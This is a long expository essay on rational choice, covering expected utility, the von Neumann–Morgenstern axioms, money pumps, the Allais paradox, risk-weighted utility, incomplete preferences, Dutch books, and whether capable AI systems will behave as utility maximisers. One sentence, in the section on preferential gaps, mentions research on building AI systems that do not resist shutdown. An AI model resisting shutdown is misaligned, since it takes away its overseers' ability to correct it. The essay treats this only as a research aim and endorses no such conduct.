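# What a perfectly rational choice would be, for a person or an AI system, and why the standard is hard to apply

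## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Central to it is the ideal agent, an imagined chooser who perfectly meets a stated standard of rationality and so serves as a benchmark for real agents. The question here is what such an agent's choice would look like, and whether it would look the same for a human being and an AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the usual answer for a person, which is that someone is perfectly rational if they rank consequences by the principle of maximising utility. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome. AI researchers adopted much the same standard from economics when they set out to build machines that act well.

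A person and a program can arguably be held to the same standard of rational choice because the standard includes almost nothing about the chooser. In *Human Rationality in Research*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2026) says that an agent should consider only the probabilities of the possible outcomes and the value each one has for it. The agent doesn't need a brain, and researchers have even asked whether the theory applies to slime mould, which has none. Hahn treats whether an AI system really reasons or decides as a largely conceptual question, but whether its behaviour fits the norms is an empirical one. A tester can look for contradictions in a system's answers, or check whether the options it proposes maximise expected utility, without first settling whether it has a mind.

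Nick Chater's *Foundations of Rationality* (2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a different reason. When we say that a person, AI system or animal has a belief or desire, we already expect it to act rationally given that belief or desire. If so, anyone who explains a chess program's move by what it "wants" is already using the standard.

In Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots*, the computer scientist David Parkes says he does not expect AI ever to be perfectly rational, because some problems will always take too much computation. He also expects AI to go wrong in ways that people do not. Not everyone accepts the standard for people, either. Hahn notes that feminist philosophers in particular have questioned whether the usual norms of reasonableness are universal.

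### CFAR and its questions

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that began in Berkeley, California, has long been interested in these questions. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to its *Mission* page. Its *About* page lists about sixty workshops before early 2020, each four and a half days long. In late 2016, CFAR announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on the thinking of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, especially AI. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), it went quiet for about five years after 2020, apart from four workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022. Its regular workshops resumed in November 2025.

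In a 2012 io9 interview, *Why you're probably not as rational as you think you are*, Galef came close to asking what a perfectly rational choice would be. She said that perfectly rational people would be as confident in a claim as the evidence warranted. They would change their minds in response to good arguments, reflect on what they most cared about, and act on it instead of staying in jobs they hated. She added that nobody is like this all the time.

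CFAR's recent questions are more practical. Salamon (2025) lists them in *What's going on at CFAR?*, a post from December: which things most deserve attention, what processes help people form true beliefs about the things that matter most, what processes lead to good results and how anyone could tell, what different kinds of "makers" (such as chemists or film crews) know, which common illusions get in the way, and where people's goals come from. Salamon also says she no longer tries to claim that CFAR runs itself in the best or most rational way. When she did, she felt that whenever a critic proposed something better, she had to change course, refute the critic, or withhold information next time to prevent the criticism.

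### Kinds of rationality, kinds of decision theory

Galef's sketch mixes two kinds of rationality that the literature distinguishes. Epistemic rationality is skill at believing what is true by weighing evidence well and responding to new information. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing actions that serve one's goals. CFAR drew both aims from the Sequences, a series of online essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its *Applied Rationality Workshops* page phrases them as "Form true beliefs" and "Achieve one's goals".

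Rational belief and rational choice are connected. Clearer Thinking's *What is Rationality?* points out that people who are mistaken about the world tend to act in ways that lead away from their goals. But a person can have one without the other. Someone who looks at a black sky, feels sure it will stay dry and leaves without an umbrella has chosen well given a bad belief. A meteorologist who hates getting wet, puts the chance of rain at 90% and also leaves without one has a sound belief but chooses badly.

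The online *Decision Theory FAQ* also distinguishes three kinds of decision theory. Normative theory is about what an ideal agent would choose, descriptive theory is about what people and other non-ideal agents actually choose, and prescriptive theory is about how non-ideal agents could do better. A survey showing that most people ignore the forecast would be descriptive, so it would not refute any normative claim about how they should use the forecast. Prescriptive advice has to suit the person who gets it. For a forgetful commuter, "hang the umbrella on the door handle" is probably better advice than any lesson in probability. Most of what CFAR teaches is prescriptive, whereas the question of the perfect choice is normative.

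### One small decision, worked in full

A commuter is about to leave home and can take an umbrella or leave it. It will either rain or stay dry. Suppose the commuter puts these utilities on the four possible outcomes:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 60 | 80 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 |

The best outcome is a dry walk with free hands, and the worst is a soaking. Carrying an umbrella when it doesn't rain scores 20 points below the best outcome. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, so doubling every number and adding five would not change which option scores highest.

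The commuter also needs a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that it will rain. Say the forecast gives a 30% chance and the commuter trusts it, so the credence is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an option *a* and possible states of the world *s*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*).

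For the two options this gives:

- Take: (0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × 80) = 18 + 56 = 74
- Leave: (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 100) = 0 + 70 = 70

So the ideal agent takes the umbrella, by a small margin. If *p* is the credence in rain, taking the umbrella is better when 60*p* + 80(1 − *p*) is greater than 100(1 − *p*). This simplifies to *p* > 0.25, which means the commuter should carry it only if the chance of rain is above a quarter.

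Now suppose the commuter leaves the umbrella at home and the day stays dry. The result is 100, the best in the table and better than the 80 the ideal agent would have got. Leaving the umbrella was still the worse choice, because on mornings like this one it scores four points lower on average than taking it, and the dry day was good luck. Galef made the general point in the io9 interview that rationality is only defined relative to the information a person has.

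So two rational people can act differently on the same morning. A neighbour who has just watched the clouds break up might put the chance of rain at 10%. With the same utilities, that neighbour gets 78 for taking an umbrella and 90 for leaving it, so leaving it is rational. Different values can also change the choice. If the neighbour were on the way to a job interview and put a soaking at −200 instead of 0, leaving the umbrella would be worth only 70, and taking it would again be the better choice. An observer who saw one person with an umbrella and another without could not tell from that alone whether either had made a mistake.

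### A test for choices and a method for making them

The sum above can serve as a criterion of rational choice or as part of a procedure for choosing, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion. A criterion is a condition that a choice either meets or fails, such as "no available option has higher expected utility". A procedure is a series of steps for arriving at a choice. Tossing a coin is a procedure, though a poor one. A commuter who takes an umbrella every morning from habit meets the criterion whenever the chance of rain is above a quarter, without calculating anything.

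Doing the sum before every choice, the obvious way to meet the criterion, can lead to a worse result by that same criterion. A commuter who spends ten minutes with pencil and paper to gain four points ends up worse off if they miss the train. In a starker example from an essay published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, working out that one should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

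The difference between a criterion and a procedure matters for AI because somebody has to build the system. Philosophers who argue about decision theory usually have a criterion in mind, while people who work on AI often mean a procedure that a system could run. Someone can accept a criterion without wanting a machine that applies it. If a machine running some other procedure would get better results, then building that machine is the better choice under a criterion that ranks choices by their results.

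Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when following it would lead an agent to adopt some other way of choosing, and they disagree about how bad this is. Critics think it discredits a criterion if an agent following it would, given the chance, rewrite itself to stop using it. Defenders reply that a correct criterion of rational choice need not be a good guide to use while choosing. Some of them add that the rival criteria have a worse fault, because in certain contrived cases an agent that follows them must take an option it knows will leave it worse off. Neither side has a conclusive argument, and which side a person takes depends largely on which of the two faults they find harder to accept.

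### What the calculation takes for granted

The umbrella calculation takes only a minute because most of the work was done before it began. It can rank only the commuter's two listed options, and a raincoat, a taxi or a look at the rain radar might be better than both. If the radar were free and never wrong, the commuter would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, for an expected utility of (0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × 100) = 88. That is 14 points better than anything in the table, and a commuter who never thought of the radar would miss that gain even by choosing perfectly between the two listed options.

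The *Decision Theory FAQ* also grants its ideal agent infinite computing power, an assumption that hardly matters for a table of four cells. But tables grow fast. A day with ten yes-or-no choices and ten yes-or-no uncertainties needs 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or over a million cells, and with twenty of each the number passes a trillion. There are often shortcuts, since many of those choices are unrelated, but no shortcut works in every case. This is why the Edge essay calls the classic notion of rationality unattainable for real agents.

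Probabilities like the 0.3 can also be hard to estimate. Weather forecasters have records of many similar days, but nobody has such records for whether a particular marriage will last or what a new kind of machine will do. The formula still requires a probability in those cases.

The table and the credences do not determine a choice until the agent adds a decision rule, which says which option to choose given credences and utilities. Taking the average is one such rule. A very cautious commuter might instead compare only the worst cases, 60 against 0, and would then carry the umbrella even at a 1% chance of rain. A commuter who compared only the best cases, 80 against 100, would leave it at home unless rain were certain. Even people who agree on averaging disagree about which probabilities to use. That dispute makes no difference in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella does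 not affect the weather and, once the commuter has read the forecast, gives no further evidence about it.

That leaves the four utilities, which the commuter simply wrote down. Expected utility theory takes an agent's goals as given, and where they come from is the last item on Salamon's list. The goals need not be selfish or cold. Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, distinguishes rationality from the unemotional manner of Mr. Spock, whom he considers comically irrational, and from the self-centred "economic man" of the textbooks. A commuter who gives the umbrella to a stranger can be as rational as one who keeps it. The theory does require an agent's preferences to be consistent, and the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 state the conditions preferences must meet before numbers like 60 and 80 can represent them.

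## Consistent preferences and the case for maximising expected utility

The commuter in the umbrella example made up the utilities of 60 and 80. Von Neumann, a mathematician, and Morgenstern, an economist, showed how to work out such numbers from the choices a person would make between two options, which are easier to observe. Some of the options must be lotteries, whose outcomes depend on chance. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, is a lottery with a 30% chance of a soaking and a 70% chance of a dry walk with free hands.

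Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X doesn't, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. And *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y is a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, states the four axioms roughly like this:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as a tie.
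- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, for which *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z. A small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth running for a chance of the best one, and a large enough risk isn't.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of some other thing into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

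Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. As abramdemski puts it in *VNM Theorem*, rational choice then means picking whatever does best on average.

### Where the 60 and the 80 come from

We can give the soaking a utility of 0 and the dry walk with free hands a utility of 100. To find the utility of the wet walk under the umbrella, we ask the commuter to choose between that walk for certain and a lottery with a chance *p* of the dry walk with free hands and a soaking otherwise. If *p* is 0.99 the commuter will take the lottery, and if it is 0.01 they won't. Continuity guarantees that the commuter is indifferent at some value of *p* in between, and independence guarantees that there is only one such value. If it is 0.6,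 the wet walk under the umbrella has a utility of 60. If the same test for carrying the umbrella on a dry day gives 0.8, that outcome has a utility of 80.

The expected utility formula follows by substitution. Taking the umbrella means a 30% chance of the wet walk and a 70% chance of carrying it in the dry. The commuter is indifferent between each of these outcomes and some lottery over the best outcome, a dry walk with free hands, and the worst, a soaking. Independence allows each outcome to be replaced with its lottery. Taking the umbrella then amounts to a (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.74 chance of the best outcome and a soaking otherwise, while leaving it at home gives a 0.70 chance of the best outcome. These chances, expressed as percentages, are the expected utilities of 74 and 70. Since both options are now lotteries over the same two outcomes, the commuter prefers taking the umbrella,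 which has the higher chance of the better one.

Averaging therefore adds no assumption about how to treat risk, because the utilities already reflect the commuter's caution. For someone who would rather have $50 than an even chance of $100, the utility of $50 is more than halfway from the utility of nothing to the utility of $100.

The axioms put no limit on what an agent may value. A commuter who loved getting soaked could satisfy all four, as could one who cared only about owning as many umbrellas as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, though Leonard Savage later proved a version that derives them from preferences too.

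Nothing in the proof shows that anyone ought to obey the axioms. For that, philosophers have often turned to money pumps.

### The dean's $60

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson begins *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job negotiation in 1955. A dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank means only $500 less in salary. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 is enough to make up for the lower rank. So the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

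The argument's premise is that it's irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. If cyclic preferences lead an otherwise sensible person to do that, the preferences must be irrational.

An obvious objection is that the candidate could see it coming. Take a version in which only the last swap costs money. A candidate who knows the whole plan can reason backwards: "If I accept B, I'll then pay $20 to get A back, and I'd rather have C than that." So the candidate swaps A for C, stops there and pays nothing. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump, and he changes the offers to get round it:

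| The dean's offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship | A, less $20 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2. Swap it for the associate professorship | B | Go to offer 3 |
| 3. Swap it for the assistant professorship | C | A |

At offer 3 the candidate would take C, which they prefer to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A less $20 and B. The candidate prefers A to B even after paying $20, so they pay. Refusing all three offers would have left them with A for free, but in this version they pay because they foresee that they wouldn't refuse all three. If small changes in money don't disturb the cycle, the candidate can lose more than $1,000,000 over a longer chain of such offers.

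### Ways to refuse

Some people would refuse offer 1 on principle. They would describe the outcome as "A, less $20, when I could have had A for nothing", and they like that much less than plain "A, less $20". Gustafsson replies that if any difference in an outcome's history can make it a different outcome, no series of choices will count as inconsistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. He argues that a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, and that caring about it for its own sake is irrational. Yet many people resent overpaying, apart from the money itself, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken.

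Another way out is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it even when a later offer looks better. A resolute candidate plans to refuse every offer and ends up with A. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all. If the candidate still prefers C when offer 3 arrives, then refusing it goes against their own preference, all things considered. If making the plan changes the preference, then the candidate escapes only by giving up their cyclic preferences, which is Gustafsson's point. If making the plan leaves the candidate unable to accept offer 3, they have used an option that the original problem didn't include. And a candidate who values sticking to plans for its own sake needs some reason to care now about a plan that has lost its original purpose.

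These replies depend on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. Someone who rejects the principle can keep cyclic preferences without losing money. But in the dean's office, they would have to turn down C for A while preferring C, and it is strange to call that choice rational. So the case against cyclic preferences seems strong, though it isn't a proof.

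Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations they happen to face, so it doesn't matter to him that few people will ever meet such a dean.

Critics also object that money-pump arguments would count even expected utility maximisers as irrational. Suppose a dealer offers a little more money at every step, forever, but takes it all back, plus a penalty, from anyone who never stops. Each step looks like an improvement, so a maximiser might seem bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that an agent who foresaw accepting every later offer would refuse the first one, so rationality can't require accepting them all.

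He has only something close to a money pump for continuity. His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. Such a person would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to remove a one-in-a-million risk. This looks excessive, but the person gets a lower risk of death for the money, so it isn't strictly exploitation.

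### The Allais choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The best-known case of risk aversion is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer the certain $1 million in the first choice but the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

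It helps to picture a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5m | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets. Under independence, tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect either decision, so anyone who takes the certain $1 million should also take the 11% chance of $1 million.

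No utility function fits the common pattern. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the certain million means that

*u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), and so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), and so 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1).

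The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The contradiction remains even if the fifth million means less to people than the first, because that only changes the values of *u*.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the possible responses: give up expected utility theory, call the common pattern irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the theory fits. A redescriber might say that getting nothing after passing up a guaranteed million is worse than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. These would then be different outcomes with different utilities, and the contradiction would disappear.

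Gustafsson calls the pattern irrational and builds a money pump for it. In a version with made-up fees, a person holds a ticket that depends on a fair coin. Heads gives them the 11% chance of $1 million, and tails gives them the gamble. After the toss, a dealer will offer a swap for $2: the 10% chance of $5 million if the coin came up heads, or a certain $1 million if it came up tails. Someone with the common preferences would accept either swap. Before the toss, though, they have a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not they will swap. Since they can see that they will otherwise spend $2, they pay the dealer $1 in advance to call off the swaps, which they could have refused for free.

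This argument also relies on decision-tree separability, which requires the person to choose after the toss as though there had never been one. That requirement is easier to doubt here than in the dean's office, because someone who cares about how risky the whole arrangement is has a reason to consider how else the coin could have landed.

### Adding an attitude to risk

Buchak gives up expected utility theory because she thinks people can reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is, as well as about each outcome by itself. Her alternative uses the agent's attitude to risk as well as the usual utilities and credences, as one of her critics explains in *Buchak on Risk and Rationality* (2014).

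To find an option's risk-weighted expected utility, list its outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, since the agent will get at least that. Then add each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that far:

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(P(*x*ᵢ or better)) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)], summing from *i* = 2 to *n*.

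The function *r* rises from 0 at no chance to 1 at certainty. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. Suppose such an agent has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The Allais options then come out like this:

- Certain million: 1
- Gamble: (0.99² × 1) + (0.10² × 1) = 0.9901
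- 11% chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 10% chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So the agent takes the certain million in one choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other, as many people do. Reducing the chance of getting at least a million from 100% to 99% lowers a gamble's value for this agent by almost twice as much as it would for an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities.

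The same critic later argued that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, by including the risk in the description of the outcomes. That works, but the standard theory then rules out very little, because a theorist can explain away almost any pair of choices by finding some difference between the outcomes. Buchak's theory keeps the outcomes simple but adds a function that each person sets for themselves. Her cautious agent would also pay the dealer $1 before the coin toss, unless it could stick to a plan. Anyone who finds that absurd has a good reason to keep independence, though people who find the Allais choices sensible probably won't give them up to save a dollar.

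### Options that don't rank

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). A person whose preferences are incomplete will still choose something when forced to. Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, which completeness allows, or have a preferential gap, which it forbids. Thornley illustrates the difference with small improvements. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if it contains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar.

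The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the same test to argue that some options are "on a par", meaning comparable but neither better, worse nor equal. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes through her example of a diner choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. The diner finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would make the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would have been tastier than the sorbet, so they weren't equal. The diner has just eaten some of each, so doesn't lack information either.

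Not everyone agrees that this shows a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) lists rival explanations: the chooser may not know some relevant fact, "tastier" may be too vague to settle the case, or the values may be impossible to compare. If the diner is only missing a fact, the ideal agent's ranking may be complete even though the diner's isn't.

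Chang thinks a person can still choose rationally between options on a par, by drifting into one or committing to it. Villiger's example is someone torn between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. They create a new reason to go into medicine by deciding to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. Expected utility theory assumes the utilities exist before the choice, so it can't account for a reason that the choice creates.

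Transformative choices raise a different problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what being a parent is like without becoming one, so a childless person can't assign a utility to it. Parenthood may also change what the person values, and decision theory doesn't settle how to weigh their future preferences against their present ones. They could ask parents, but as Villiger points out, another person's utilities mean nothing without at least two shared reference points, just as "40 degrees" means nothing to someone who doesn't know which scale the thermometer uses. Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" require less, but they don't supply the numbers the formula needs.

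A theorist can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, so that the agent prefers X to Y only if every function in the set ranks X higher. For the would-be physician, one function might give more weight to helping people and another to understanding the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists think rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes and doesn't require a judgement on everything. Most of them follow Richard Jeffrey and require instead that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled without violating the other axioms.

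### Whether gaps cost anything

Gustafsson thinks completeness is a requirement too. In his view, it's enough to have a way of ranking two options when the need arises, without having ranked every pair in advance, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having the answer stored.

His money pump for completeness works on Thornley's collector, who starts with the egg and has no preference between it and the album, even when either comes with a charge of a dollar or two. A dealer makes four offers in order, and accepting any one of them ends the deal: pay $1 and keep the egg, pay $2 and keep the egg, swap the egg for the album, or swap the egg for the album and pay $1. The collector might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so it is safer to take the album at the third, when it is free. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to the album, and because the collector has no preference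 between the album and the egg less $2, they might accept or refuse that offer too. Refusing the first offer could then end with paying $2 for the egg, and couldn't lead to anything the collector prefers to the egg less $1, so they pay $1 to keep an egg they already had.

Thornley's defence is that the collector can adopt the rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. If they have refused to pay $1 to keep the egg, they won't pay $2, and if they have refused the free album, they won't pay $1 for it. They end up with the egg or the album and lose nothing. If the collector can foresee the offers and has transitive strict preferences, the rule never makes them act against a preference, because it only settles choices that their preferences leave open. Gustafsson objects that options the collector has already turned down are no longer relevant.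 But that means at most that the collector may break the rule, and they can still follow it.

Thornley mainly disputes a claim common among AI safety researchers, that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent either maximises expected utility or lets others exploit it. He finds that none of the cited results proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The Dutch book results are, but they concern credences, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. This is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but Gustafsson's money pumps against cycles and against the Allais choices don't assume it, so they also apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

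John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them. They imagine sharing pizzas and swapping one topping for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to give up his veto with some probability. If they set the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the deal's only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer. Once no such deals are left, a single utility function describes the pair.

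Wentworth and Lorell admit that their traders ignore the future while swapping pizzas but plan for it when making the deal, and that two people who expect different offers might not agree on any probabilities. The example also depends on the pair keeping what they have whenever they disagree. An agent that instead picked arbitrarily and followed Thornley's rule would already avoid ending up with something worse than it had turned down. So the example shows that some agents with preferential gaps gain by filling them, but not that all would. The question matters to Thornley because he has proposed using these gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

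### Would AI systems conform?

Applied to AI, the argument becomes a prediction that capable systems will behave like expected utility maximisers because they won't let others exploit them. The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025) that this argument fails, partly because there is no true money pump against agents that violate continuity.

He also doubts that capable systems will always avoid exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because hardly anyone manages to pump money out of a board this way. A system benefits from immunity only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and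 can make the right offers. Even a perfectly consistent agent can be cheated by fraudsters and better-informed traders. Immunity also takes computation, and effort that could have gone into making the system better at something else. Gustafsson could accept all this, since he doesn't care how likely exploitation is, but the likelihood matters to someone predicting how AI systems will behave.

Bales's last objection is that the prediction rules out almost no behaviour. Suppose a system pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to get the apple back. An observer can still call it an expected utility maximiser by supposing that it values a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. To predict what a system will do, we need to know something about what it is likely to want. Bales thinks a weaker claim may still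 hold, namely that competition and training push systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences are the wrong standard for AI systems. They hold that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that maximising it isn't enough to make an agent rational, because the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. People also base their preferences on reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses the reasons and values behind them. The usual training data makes this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply it must pick one of two answers and aren't allowed to say that the two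 can't be compared. Villiger notes a similar problem with learning from behaviour. Someone who commits to tennis when tennis and soccer are on a par will keep choosing tennis, just as if they had preferred it from the start.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow norms that suit their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. The axioms don't cover all of good conduct, so this is a fair objection to treating consistent preferences as the whole of it. The objection to consistency itself is weaker, because an assistant whose norms conflict, say over honesty and tact, still has to trade one against the other, and its trade-offs could be circular. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept some consistency, since they suggest tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task, even if no single utility function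 covers everything the systems do. For example, a translation program and a route planner on the same phone don't need a common scale for comparing translation quality with driving time.

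## Ideal beliefs, starting assumptions and learning

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, and the commuter took theirs from a weather forecast. Often there is no forecast, and an agent has to supply its own credences. Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three such laws:

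- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a credence of 1.
- If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

It follows that the credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. Credences that obey all three laws are called coherent. People can easily break these laws, for instance by feeling 60% sure of rain while looking at the clouds and 60% sure of a dry day while reading the forecast.

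### A bet on rain and a bet on no rain

Suppose the commuter really does have a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. By their own lights, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for rain | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Ticket for no rain | −60 cents | +40 cents |
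| Total | −20 cents | −20 cents |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together guarantee a loss. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the commuter instead, paying 80 cents for the pair and collecting $1. Anyone who breaks any of the three laws is open to a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1955 Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved the converse, that no finite set of fair bets guarantees a loss to a coherent agent. The argument needs both results, because coherence would be no protection if coherent agents were equally exposed.

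As with money pumps, the victim can refuse to trade. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that the bookmaker could take the other side of every bet and hand the commuter a guaranteed 20 cents. He calls this a "Czech book". His answer is that agents should accept bets on better than fair terms as well as fair ones. Coherent agents can then make guaranteed gains too, but only incoherent ones are open to guaranteed losses.

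Ramsey and de Finetti thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which makes the argument stronger. The commuter values the two tickets at $1.20 in total, although the pair is clearly worth exactly $1. That is a mistake even if no bookmaker exploits it. This reasoning assumes that a pair of tickets should be worth the sum of what each is worth alone, which someone could deny.

The law about logical truths is harder to defend. If someone has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth, a credence of 0.5 seems sensible, but it leaves them open to a sure loss. Certainty would protect them if they guessed right. So avoiding a sure loss and following the evidence can require different credences.

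### Closer to the truth in every case

Some philosophers would rather not rest a claim about belief on money at all. In 1998 James Joyce, an American philosopher, argued for probabilism from accuracy instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the argument in its current form. Give each true claim the value 1 and each false claim the value 0. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and the claim's value and adding up the squares. If it rains, the commuter's penalty is

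(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

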